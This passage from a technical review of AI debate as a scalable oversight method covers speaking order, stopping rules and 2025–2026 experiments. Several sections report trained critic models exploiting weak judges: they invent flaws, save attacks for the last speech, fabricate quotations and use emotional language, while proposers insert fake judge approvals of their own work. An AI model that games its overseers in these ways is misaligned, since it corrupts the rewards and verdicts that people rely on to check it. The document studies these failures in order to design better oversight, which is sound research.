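This works because a theorem guarantees that a single flaw will show up in many places. Adding evidence for each step does not have the same effect. If each step in a ten-step chain is supported by nine pieces of evidence, most of which must hold, a liar has to falsify five of the 90 pieces to break one step. Bob then has a 5 in 90 chance of picking a false piece, so ρ rises from 10 for the original chain to 18.

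The extra evidence can still protect an honest argument against the judge's isolated mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they have not yet proved a theorem based on this idea. AISI warns that human biases are often similar across people and over time, so additional answers may just contain the same mistake.

Mathematicians can rewrite any formal proof so that a reader can check it by sampling a few places. The usual method turns its steps into polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials have the same value at only a few points, so one false step changes almost every value and a random check is likely to expose it.

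The method fails when the steps include human judgements, because most of the new values do not correspond to any question a person could answer. Irving made the related point, in reply to Barnes, that such a rewriting would produce plenty of evidence, but the protocol also requires an honest Alice to know the answers to all the new sub-claims.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves a general limit on this approach. No short argument can verify every computation that consults a random oracle, a black box with unpredictable answers. This holds even if the verifier can ask follow-up questions and the dishonest side has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

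They also found an exception. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, their verifier needs to ask it only one question. A database can be converted into this form, so the method could help check claims about a large collection of records, but nobody knows how to convert human judgement this way.

How often real questions have robust arguments is an empirical matter. In the same 2025 discussion, Jacob Pfau, who works on AI debate, proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook proof uses a certain theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can describe a different correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau chose this kind of question because it resembles research advice, and he did not know what independent evidence would look like.

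## Who speaks when, and who speaks last

In a halving debate, Bob gains no special advantage by moving last, because the judge checks the final step he picks. A debate in ordinary English often ends with a speech, and if Bob gives that speech, nobody can answer it. Researchers call this benefit the last-mover advantage. In 2026, four groups tested how AI debates change with the number and order of speeches, and their results partly conflict.

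### One solution or two

Debaters can have equal roles, where each proposes an answer and argues that it is better than the other's, or unequal roles, where a proposer gives a solution and a critic attacks it. In this section, Alice is the proposer and Bob is the critic.

Equal roles can leave the debaters with little to argue about, even though they look fairer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* dropped its two-proposer version early because debaters had no reason to engage with each other when the judge scored only their final answers. Another group found that two copies of a model often wrote essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about details that did not matter. Experimenters can assign opposing answers, but then one debater may have to defend a false one, which the 2018 proposal tried to avoid.

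A critic always has a reason to look for mistakes. Pairing a proposer with a critic also suits training, because users will see only the proposal afterwards. However, one job may be easier than the other. When debaters have equal roles, the experimenter can cancel out an imbalance by having them swap sides and averaging the results, but this doesn't work for a proposer and a critic.

### Taking turns or writing at the same time

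When debaters take turns, the second speaker in each round has already read the first speaker's argument. When they write simultaneously, each sees only the earlier rounds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. When they took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in all but one pairing of models. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment shows a bias in the judge but cannot show how many verdicts were wrong.

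When debaters alternate turns, the second speaker has two advantages, because it can tailor its argument to the opponent's and the judge reads its argument last. With simultaneous turns, neither debater can respond to the other's latest speech, and the experimenter can show the judge the same speeches in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment on little-known technologies. Swapping the speeches of an alternating debate would make no sense, because the judge would read the second speaker's reply before the speech it answers.

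### What Bob gains by waiting

Suppose Bob has an objection to Alice's solution and can raise it either early or in the last speech. The objection may point to a real flaw or to one he has made up. The hypothetical figures below give the chance that the judge rejects the solution.

| Bob's objection | Alice can reply | Alice cannot reply |
|---|---|---|
| A real flaw | 80% | 90% |
| An invented flaw | 10% | 70% |

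Waiting until Alice can't reply improves Bob's chances by 10 points if the flaw is real and by 60 if he made it up. Training that rewards him for winning will therefore teach him to save his objections until then, when invented ones succeed far more often. The judge also loses most of the benefit of the debate, because without Alice's reply the verdict depends mostly on how convincing Bob sounds and much less on whether the flaw exists.

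If the debate has only one solution and one critique, Bob has no earlier turn in which to hold anything back. But he still writes after reading Alice's whole solution, and she can't answer him. Giving Alice the last speech instead lets her defend a real flaw with an invented argument that Bob can't answer.

### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

In July 2026, four researchers published a training experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as similar to their own. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to propose and criticise solutions to the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the short protocol, Alice gave a solution and Bob gave a critique. The long one added a rebuttal from Alice and a final speech from Bob, so Bob spoke last in both.

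The researchers compared these protocols with two ways of training Alice alone, rewarding her either according to the judge's decision or for matching the true answer. With the weak judge, both debate protocols produced more accurate proposals than training Alice alone on the judge's decisions, but less accurate ones than training her on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already recognise almost every correct solution.

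The critic learned to fool the judge. It attacked every solution in harsh, emotional language, often complaining that it was not a complete proof. In the long protocol, Bob learned to say the solution looked correct in his first speech and condemn it in his last. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

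Alice's proposals kept improving anyway, probably because the training method compared her eight attempts at each question and reinforced those that scored above average. Suppose half of her attempts are right, and the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct only 54% of the time, but a right attempt still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so Alice learns to give correct answers.

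The researchers attributed Bob's behaviour to the rules, which always rewarded him for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong and never let Alice answer his last attack. They expected other models to learn the same trick under the same rules. The published comparison used a single training run per protocol, so the size of the improvement in Alice's proposals is uncertain.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

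Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied similar protocols without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read the arguments about each solution and then estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

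The researchers imitated a better-trained critic by sampling ten critiques and keeping the one most damaging to the solution. They imitated a better-trained proposer by sampling ten solutions and keeping the one that did best against those critiques. This method, called best-of-N, lets researchers strengthen one side without changing the other.

One experiment used 28 questions drawn from programming problems, puzzles with coloured grids, and theorems to prove in Lean. When programming solutions were chosen only to please the judge, Alice won more often but was right less often. This is judge hacking, or winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on the programming and Lean questions. A rebuttal from Alice raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy while helping Alice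 win.

The researchers also tested giving Alice as much extra room to think as the critique and rebuttal had used. Debate still did better on programming and grids, so the extra speeches did more there than add computation. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

Choosing the harshest of ten critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy overall, but the effect varied between cases. In one programming problem, a marker moves at random around a star-shaped map, and the program must calculate the average number of moves the marker needs to visit every point. Alice's program used a wrong formula. The judge still gave her a 59% chance of being right after reading a weak critique in which the formula appeared to fit several small cases. According to a stronger critique, the correct answer for a map with a centre and two end points was 4, whereas the formula gives 6. After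 reading that critique, the judge gave Alice no chance of being right.

The correct answer in this case is 5, because the marker reaches the first end point in one move and then takes an average of four more to reach the other. So the critic chose the right test but miscounted, and used a wrong number to persuade the judge of the right verdict. In another problem, no critique contained a working counterexample, and choosing the harshest one lowered accuracy.

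A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over several ordinary critiques. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The main study also had wide uncertainty, so it may have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

### A critic with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both Alice and Bob. Debate produced slightly more accurate solutions to mathematics problems than training with the judge alone, closing about 45% of the gap between that method and training on the true answers.

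This result depended on limiting the length of the critique Bob showed the judge. Bob could reason privately at any length, but lost reward if his critique exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed without a limit. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and used more bold type.

When Alice trained alone, she learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, approving her own solution. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. When she trained with Bob as her critic, she did not develop this habit, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

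Bob sometimes helped the judge as the protocol intended. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. Bob pointed out in a few sentences that her solution relied on a value no permitted numbers could produce, and the judge confirmed it. He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a question meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the judge's eight votes.

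A rebuttal from Alice did not help the usual judge any further. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. With this weaker judge, a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level the usual judge reached with a single critique. But Alice also used capital letters and accusations in her rebuttals, so better arguments were not the only cause of the improvement.

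### One critique and no training

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal asked whether debate helps a weaker model grade a stronger model's work. The critic read the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The two sides then wrote further speeches simultaneously.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It runs from 0 to 1. A judge who accepted every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but would score only 0.378. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives these scores, including later tests on mathematics:

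| Task and models | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles, Gemini | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles, Claude Opus | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, larger Qwen pair | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, smaller Qwen pair | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
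| Mathematics, larger Qwen pair | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, smaller Qwen pair | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, the critic's first message raised the score by 0.14 to 0.19 compared with the solution alone. The later speeches never added more than 0.02, and in the last row they lowered the score by 0.05. In mathematics, much of debate's lead over a one-sided defence came from the defence making the judge worse.

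The critic helped most when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check. When it reached a correct verdict on code, it had tested the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. When the critic was wrong, this judge was much less likely to reach the right verdict.

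In discussion of the work, Julian Michael objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent. The researchers accepted that their debate was not adversarial. Their result is good evidence that one sincere critique can be enough, but it does not show what would happen with a critic trained to win.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Did the debaters train? | Effect of a critique | Effect of further speeches |
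|---|---|---|---|
| July experiment with Qwen3-30B | Yes | Better proposals than with a weak judge alone | Critic saved its attack for the end |
| Arcadia Alignment | No, best of ten attempts | Less judge hacking on code and Lean | Helped on code and grids, hurt on Lean |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Higher, more lasting accuracy | Helped only with a weakened judge |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No | Helped three of five pairs of models | No measurable effect |

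Training explains part of the disagreement about rebuttals. An untrained critic that is allowed to agree with the solution usually gives its honest opinion in its first message, so later speeches have little to correct. A critic trained to win may invent a flaw, and then Alice's reply gives the judge information it needs. Earlier tests with untrained debaters fit this explanation, since they also found little benefit from extra rounds.

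How much Alice's reply helps also depends on the strength of the judge. A judge who can work through the mathematics will often see without her help that Bob's objection is false. A weaker judge needs the reply but must be able to follow it. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge apparently could, while the smaller Qwen judge did worse with more speeches.

The task may explain why a rebuttal hurt on Lean. If the debaters disagree about a program, one of them can suggest an input and work out the result by hand. But whether a Lean proof is valid can depend on exactly what a built-in command does, and the judge could not run the command to check. A confident defence may therefore persuade the judge more than it should. In practice, nobody would need to debate such a proof, because Lean's own checker could immediately determine whether it is valid.

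The July experiment and Kenton and colleagues' experiment both trained the debaters on mathematics, but the judge became less reliable in the first and stayed fairly reliable in the second. Kenton and colleagues point out that the July model had almost mastered its problems before training began. When most solutions are correct, Bob has few real flaws to find and can win only by inventing them. The July critic could also write more, and its judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues' critic also came to dominate the game when there was no word limit, so both experiments suggest that training a critic to win will by default teach it to exploit the judge.

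The results conflict most sharply on whether the critic needs to train. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did as well as a selected one. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train did no better than no critic. Best-of-N may be too weak a test to show the difference. It chooses among solutions that an unchanged model was already likely to write, whereas thousands of training steps can teach Alice a trick that works on every question if Bob stays the same, so Bob would have to learn too. Testing this would require two long training runs that differ only in whether the critic learns.

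### Closing at the same time

The July researchers suggested having both sides write their closing statements simultaneously. Bob could no longer wait for Alice's final defence and tailor his attack to it. But he could still save an invented flaw for his closing statement, and Alice would have to guess what it was to answer it.

The judge must also read one statement before the other, and this order often affects AI judges. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that ended the debate, and Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges favoured answers in certain positions. Showing the statements in both orders and averaging the verdicts would remove this bias, but would require judging every debate twice.

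Speaking last is not always an advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), groups of AI models discussed a question and then voted, with no judge. The groups were more accurate when the strongest model spoke first, because it then had more influence on the others. Developers therefore have to measure which position a new judge favours.

### Penalising baseless critiques

Another suggestion from the July researchers is a large penalty for Bob whenever Alice can show that his critique is baseless. This would make inventing flaws risky, but it could also silence honest doubts. Suppose Bob earns 1 if his objection succeeds, loses p if it proves baseless, and earns nothing if he stays silent. If he thinks the flaw is real with probability q, he gains by speaking only when

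q > p / (1 + p).

With a penalty of 1, a reviewer should speak only if he is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, only if he is more than 75% sure. A reviewer who sees a 20% chance of a serious error should usually mention it, which calls for a penalty below 0.25. But a penalty that low no longer deters him from inventing flaws unless the judge catches nearly all of them.

Somebody also has to decide which critiques are baseless. If the judge who believed a critique makes that decision, baseless critiques will often go unpenalized, and Alice may learn to call every critique baseless. She also needs a turn after Bob's, which gives her the last word.

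Elasky and colleagues propose a different reward for their next experiments. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong. A critic would then have a reason to accept a correct solution. However, penalizing debaters who agree on a wrong answer requires a way to know the right one, which developers lack on the tasks where they most need debate. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in early runs and found no improvement over training with the judge alone.

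### Policy debate and its last speech

The ban on new arguments in rebuttals comes from American policy debate and addresses the problem of a critic who holds back arguments until the end. In the college version, one team of two supports a proposal and the other opposes it. The teams alternate, supporters first, through four nine-minute speeches that set out their arguments, each followed by three minutes of questions from the other side. They then alternate through four six-minute rebuttals, with the opponents going first and the supporters last.

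The side that has to prove its case therefore speaks both first and last. In return, the opponents get two speeches in a row in the middle, and a supporter then has six minutes to answer fifteen minutes of argument. Judges know to ignore any new argument in the final speech. In AI debate, these rules would give Alice the last word but not let her use it for a defence Bob had never seen.

A former debater who now works on AI debate has suggested combining the ban with simultaneous speeches, because the ban alone still lets the second speaker tailor a reply, and simultaneous speeches alone still let debaters save their best points. Another remedy is to let Alice give up part of her reward for one more round when Bob's last claim is badly wrong.

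Former debaters raise other doubts besides the difficulty of recognising a new argument. One notes that in the most competitive formats little is fixed except the two sides, the speech lengths and a topic that the debaters often ignore. Another warns that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse mathematically and may weaken self-play, which works best when both players have similar jobs.

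Banning new evidence in rebuttals still leaves debaters other ways to sway the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They told the AI debaters to follow this ban, then rewrote one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early fact. Among 369 readers, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whichever suspect it accused. The researchers had kept only changes that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. They also didn't test debates without the ban, which may have prevented worse tricks.

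### Whether the critic must be honest

Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob does not have to be honest, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case for a client, guilty or not. If Alice's answer survives Bob's best attack, developers have more reason to trust it.

Some of their results support this. In one test with the weakened judge, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge. Alice learned in training to ignore her instruction and solve the problems correctly, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse. In the July experiment, too, a critic whose objections were often baseless still led to better proposals.

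Telling Bob to be honest would not help much. Kenton and colleagues usually instructed him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic instructed to find the strongest evidence against Alice.

The argument for a dishonest critic works only if the protocol is close to complete, meaning that a correct Alice usually wins despite the critic's lies. The July protocol moved further from this standard during training, as the judge rejected more correct solutions. Alice could still learn from small differences in reward, but those differences will disappear if the judge comes to reject nearly everything. She may also start writing solutions that are hard to attack rather than correct.

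A second objection is that in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so developers discard Bob's speeches but keep the network that learned to write them. Kenton and colleagues say the main purpose of debate is to prevent mistaken rewards from teaching a model bad habits that spread to other tasks. A reward for inventing a quotation is one such mistaken reward. The habit may stay confined to Bob's role, but the experiment measured accuracy in mathematics, not honesty on other tasks. Training two separate models would avoid the problem but double the memory needed.

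Developers who want to run debates after training, to check an important answer, also need a critic that doesn't attack every solution equally hard, because users learn nothing from such attacks. Kenton and colleagues count Bob's tricks among the main drawbacks of their method. The word limit restrains those tricks, but it may also leave Bob too little space to explain a subtle flaw.

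## How a protocol decides that a debate is over

The last speaker has an advantage only because the debate stops before anyone can reply. The stopping rule therefore determines which claims go unanswered, and a losing debater has a reason to end the debate early or prolong it.

| The debate ends when | What a losing debater can do |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of turns have passed | Stall until the turns run out, or save a bold claim for the last one |
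| It reaches a set depth | Steer it so that the flaw lies below the last level |
| No objection is still in dispute | Concede a point whose importance the judge will miss, or dispute everything to keep going |
| The judge has heard enough | Make a strong impression early, before the other side can reply |
| The debaters agree | Refuse to give way until the other side does |
| Neither debater will pay for another round | Pay for delay, if it is worth the price |

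Most experiments use a fixed number of turns. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues set three rounds and told the debaters they could not concede. This rule prevents tactical concessions, but it also makes a debater keep arguing after finding that it is wrong.

Stalling helps a debater most when it leads to a draw. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If a dishonest debater can always force a draw, lying scores as well as honesty does against an equally honest opponent, so training favours neither. Barnes and colleagues listed forced draws among their unsolved problems and worried that cross-examination might create new ways to cause them. A protocol can count every draw as a win for one side, as in the chess debate, where Bob wins unless Alice checkmates him. But then Bob only has to hold out, so such games also need something like chess's repetition rule or Arbitrum's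 clocks.

### Debates that reveal one fact at a time

Kovařík and Carey studied how long a debate has to be, using a simplified model based on the pixel game. In this model, called feature debate, the world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The debaters know every value. The judge knows only how likely the different combinations are. The rules are:

1. The question has a true answer between 0 and 1, which depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Each debater names a number.
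2. Chance decides who starts. The debaters then take turns revealing the value of one feature, and nobody may reveal the same feature twice.
3. After N arguments each, or 2N in total, the judge calculates the expected answer from the revealed values.
4. Each debater earns the distance between the judge's estimate and the opponent's answer, minus the distance between the estimate and its own answer.

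If Alice says 1, Bob says 0 and the judge ends at 0.9, Alice earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and Bob earns −0.8. The model leaves out lies about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

Such a debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them, whatever the other does. The judge therefore always reaches the true answer.

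This guarantee disappears if the answer depends on one more feature. In the worst case, the error is then 1, the largest possible. Suppose a claim is true only if N + 1 conditions all hold, and the judge considers each of them extremely unlikely. All of them hold, but Alice has time to reveal only N. Bob spends his turns on irrelevant features, and the judge's estimate stays close to 0. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs many more arguments than the other.

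The average error can also be large. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the N + 1 features have the value 1, and each feature is as likely to be 1 as 0. The judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the judge has seen every feature. The debaters' best answer is therefore 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 in every possible world.

### One more argument reverses the winner

In a variant of this odd-or-even question, the judge changes sides after every argument. A lamp has five switches and is on if an odd number of them are up. The judge knows that each switch has a 1% chance of being up. In fact all five are up, so the lamp is on. Alice says it is on, and Bob says it is off. Each has two arguments, and Alice goes first.

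| Switches revealed | Who revealed the latest one | Judge's estimate that the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 4.8% |
| 1 | Alice | 96.1% |
| 2 | Bob | 2.9% |
| 3 | Alice | 98.0% |
| 4 | Bob | 1.0% |

Bob wins after four arguments, although his answer is wrong. Alice would have won if the debate had stopped after three. The judge calculates correctly. Raised switches are rare, so it is always reasonable to expect the rest to be down.

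If Bob had started, Alice would have had the last word and won. Five arguments each would remove the problem, because Alice could then reveal every switch herself.

Letting the judge stop once confident enough would not help. A judge who stops at 95% confidence decides that the lamp is off before hearing any arguments. At a threshold of 96%, the judge stops after one argument and is right; at 97%, after two and is wrong; and at 98%, after three and is right again. In the human debates of 2023, where judges chose when to stop, some mistakes also came from stopping before the other side had replied.

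A trained judge may do better than a fixed threshold. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a moderator model to decide after each round whether other models should continue discussing a problem, and then to give the final answer. On a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 35.8%. Accuracy was 28.0% when the discussion always lasted three rounds and the moderator only gave the answer, and 29.4% when the moderator chose when to stop but a majority vote decided the answer.

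Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for unstable debates by running them again with the speaking order reversed. If this changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In their model, if reversing the order moves the judge's final estimate by 0.4, perfect debaters may give an answer that is wrong by at least 0.2.

But a debate can pass this test and still reach the wrong answer. In the example with N + 1 unlikely conditions, the judge's answer ends up near 0 no matter who starts, though the true answer is 1.

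### How stalling wins

Kovařík and Carey also show how a debater can stall by telling the truth. Suppose Alice correctly says that a bridge is safe. A cracked bolt would make it unsafe, unless engineers had reinforced the joint. Cracks and reinforcements are both very rare, so the judge ignores them at first. Then Bob reveals that one bolt is cracked, and the judge's estimate that the bridge is safe drops to almost zero. Alice has to use a turn to reveal that engineers reinforced that joint, which only brings the estimate back to where it was.

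The model multiplies the original answer f by S, which is 0 if any problem lacks a fix and 1 otherwise. Bob can raise ten problems and make Alice waste ten turns answering them. If she needs three facts to explain away each problem, she can fully answer only three of his ten objections in a ten-round debate.

A longer debate solves this, but it may have to be much longer. Suppose Alice's case depends on three features, and there are ten possible problems, each of which takes three facts to fix. Counting each problem and its three facts, the answer depends on 3 + 10 × 4 = 43 features, so the theorem guarantees the truth only if each debater makes 43 arguments instead of three.

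Everything Bob says is true and relevant, so the judge can't penalise him for lying, and a ban on irrelevant arguments would not stop him. Kovařík and Carey mention a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

### When it is safe to stop early

Stopping early does less harm when each fact is independent evidence, so that, unlike a switch on the lamp, it changes the odds by the same factor whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater then uses its N strongest facts, and the speaking order doesn't matter. The result can still be wrong because the judge hasn't heard the remaining facts, but it is exactly right if those facts would cancel out.

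If the debaters present their strongest facts first, the judge can also tell when the debater who is behind can no longer catch up. Suppose Alice says 1 and Bob says 0. After four of six rounds, the odds are 8 to 1 in Alice's favour, and Bob's latest fact halved them. His two remaining facts can at most halve the odds twice, to 2 to 1, so the judge can stop the debate without changing the winner. This rule discourages Bob from saving his best fact for the end, since he may never get to use it.

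Kovařík and Carey consider this kind of independence a reasonable approximation when listing the pros and cons of a car, and an especially good one for survey answers from unconnected people. The approximation fails when facts share a hidden source.

They also consider a judge who can take in only a little information at a time. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. The first digit shows whether its value is in the upper or lower half of the range, the second narrows it to a quarter, and so on. Suppose the answer can vary by at most L in total, and the first feature accounts for up to half of this, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on. After 1 + 2 + … + n rounds, the error is at most

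L × (n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

With n = 10, the debate lasts 55 rounds and the error is at most 0.6% of L. Either side can use its turns on the digits that matter most, so the debate does not have to reveal everything.

These results make it safe to stop when the unheard arguments cannot change much. In a debate in ordinary English, the judge usually cannot tell whether that is the case, because an argument nobody has made yet could be a minor detail or could change the answer, like the fifth switch.

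### What the judge should infer from a concession

Under the 2020 rules, a debate ends at its depth limit or when no challenged objection remains. Both debaters know the depth limit, so a dishonest one can try to hide a weak claim at the last level, where the opponent has no further round to expose its flaws.

One proposed remedy is to end the debate at random, so that any claim might still face more rounds. But a debate with a 10% chance of ending after each round has only about a 14% chance of reaching its 20th round, so a flaw that takes 20 rounds to reach would usually stay hidden. Alternatively, the judge can refuse to trust any claim that isn't obvious at the last level. The best answer may then be "I suspect so, but I don't know", and a debater who claims certainty does worse.

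A debate can end when both sides have conceded every objection, and the judge then has to decide how much those concessions mean. Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that a conceded objection would more likely than not have won if the debaters had argued about it, and that there are no obvious good objections to anything else. They were "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

Suppose Bob, a dishonest debater, has a 10% chance of winning. He gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, such as one with a 15% chance. If his opponent, Alice, challenges it, the debate moves to that objection and she wins 85% of the time. If she concedes it and the judge regards it as a small correction, she may still win 90% of the time. So she concedes, and the judge, following the instructions, assumes that the objection was probably valid, even though it would have failed 85% of the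 time.

Now suppose the judge holds the concession against Alice, and her chance of winning after conceding falls to 60%. She will challenge the objection instead. Concessions then become better evidence of real mistakes, but Alice has to argue over minor points, which gives Bob more ways to prolong the debate. The correct inference from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what they expect the judge to infer. Barnes and colleagues did not find a rule that settles both when debaters should concede and what the judge should infer.

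The judge can't easily interpret silence either, because whether Bob objects depends partly on how well he thinks he is doing. He will raise an objection that works 30% of the time if he has a 10% chance of winning, but not if he has a 60% chance, because raising it would then make him worse off.

### Paying for another round

In their later work, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could keep a debate going forever. The protocol sometimes let him choose which claim to pursue. He could ask the same question again each time, so the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could understand.

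Under a rule called recursion payments, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one is willing, that debater chooses the next claim. If both are, the protocol picks one of them at random to choose it. If neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose Bob supports a claim with a circular argument. Alice gives a different answer and declines to give up part of her score to continue the debate. If Bob also declines, the judge sees two conflicting answers and trusts neither. If Bob continues, he loses more of his score and repeats the same argument, getting no closer to a claim that the judge will accept. But if Bob disputes something for which Alice has a sound argument, she can accept the loss of score and continue until the debate reaches a claim that the judge can check.

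An answer supported only by a circular or never-ending argument loses to one supported by a finite argument. It draws with another unsupported answer.

The penalty for each extra round has to suit the length of the argument. Suppose a win earns 1 point and stopping now means a draw worth 0. If Alice needs 20 rounds to win and loses 0.02 points for each, she finishes with 0.60. At 0.05 per round she finishes with 0, the same as a draw, so she has no reason to continue even though she is right. But if the penalty is too low, Bob can stall at little loss whenever delay might confuse the judge.

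Payments also work only if the honest debater, Alice, knows which claim to pick. If an argument has a flaw that neither side can find, she would be paying to pick a claim at random.

### Stopping when the experts agree

A protocol can also let the debaters settle the dispute themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two expert models that try to find the right answer together. The idea comes from mediation, where a mediator helps two sides reach an agreement instead of choosing between them.

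Each expert first answers the question alone. In each later turn, it reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict and says who has the better argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion stops as soon as the answers match, or after five turns if they never do. If both experts switch in the same turn, they have swapped answers and still disagree. At the end, a weaker model judges the debate and may reject an answer even if the experts agree on it.

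The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two experts had initially answered correctly. In the debate version, each expert had to defend its first answer for five rounds. The table shows average accuracy for two pairs of experts, with GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
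|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Seeking agreement | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Seeking agreement beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall. But debate was a low standard to beat, since it did no better than picking one of the two experts' answers at random. The debaters had no training in debate, and one of them always had to defend a wrong answer. On average, accepting the stronger expert's first answer worked slightly better than seeking agreement, although developers may not know in advance which expert is stronger.

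To control for this difference in strength, Jiang and colleagues ran another test with questions selected so that each expert was initially right about half the time. Seeking agreement still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and was 60% to 77% accurate on two of the three sets of questions, so the experts did more than defer to the stronger model. On the third and hardest set, accuracy was only 34% to 52%.

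Jiang and colleagues also prove that seeking agreement beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the experts' confidence is accurate enough. But the proof doesn't explain these results. The accuracy it guarantees is at most 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared error of the experts' stated confidence. The experts could state only low, medium or high confidence, which the researchers counted as 25%, 50% and 75%. Even an expert that is always right and always highly confident therefore has a β of 0.0625, so the guaranteed accuracy can't exceed 50%.

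### When both experts agree on an error

The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers the experts agreed on, so the judge had almost no influence on the result. Nearly every wrong verdict was an error that both experts had come to share, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

On the hardest questions, judges were right about 57% of the time after reading separate arguments from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but only about 38% of the time after the two models had sought agreement. On each of these questions, one model had started with the right answer, so the other often persuaded it to give that answer up.

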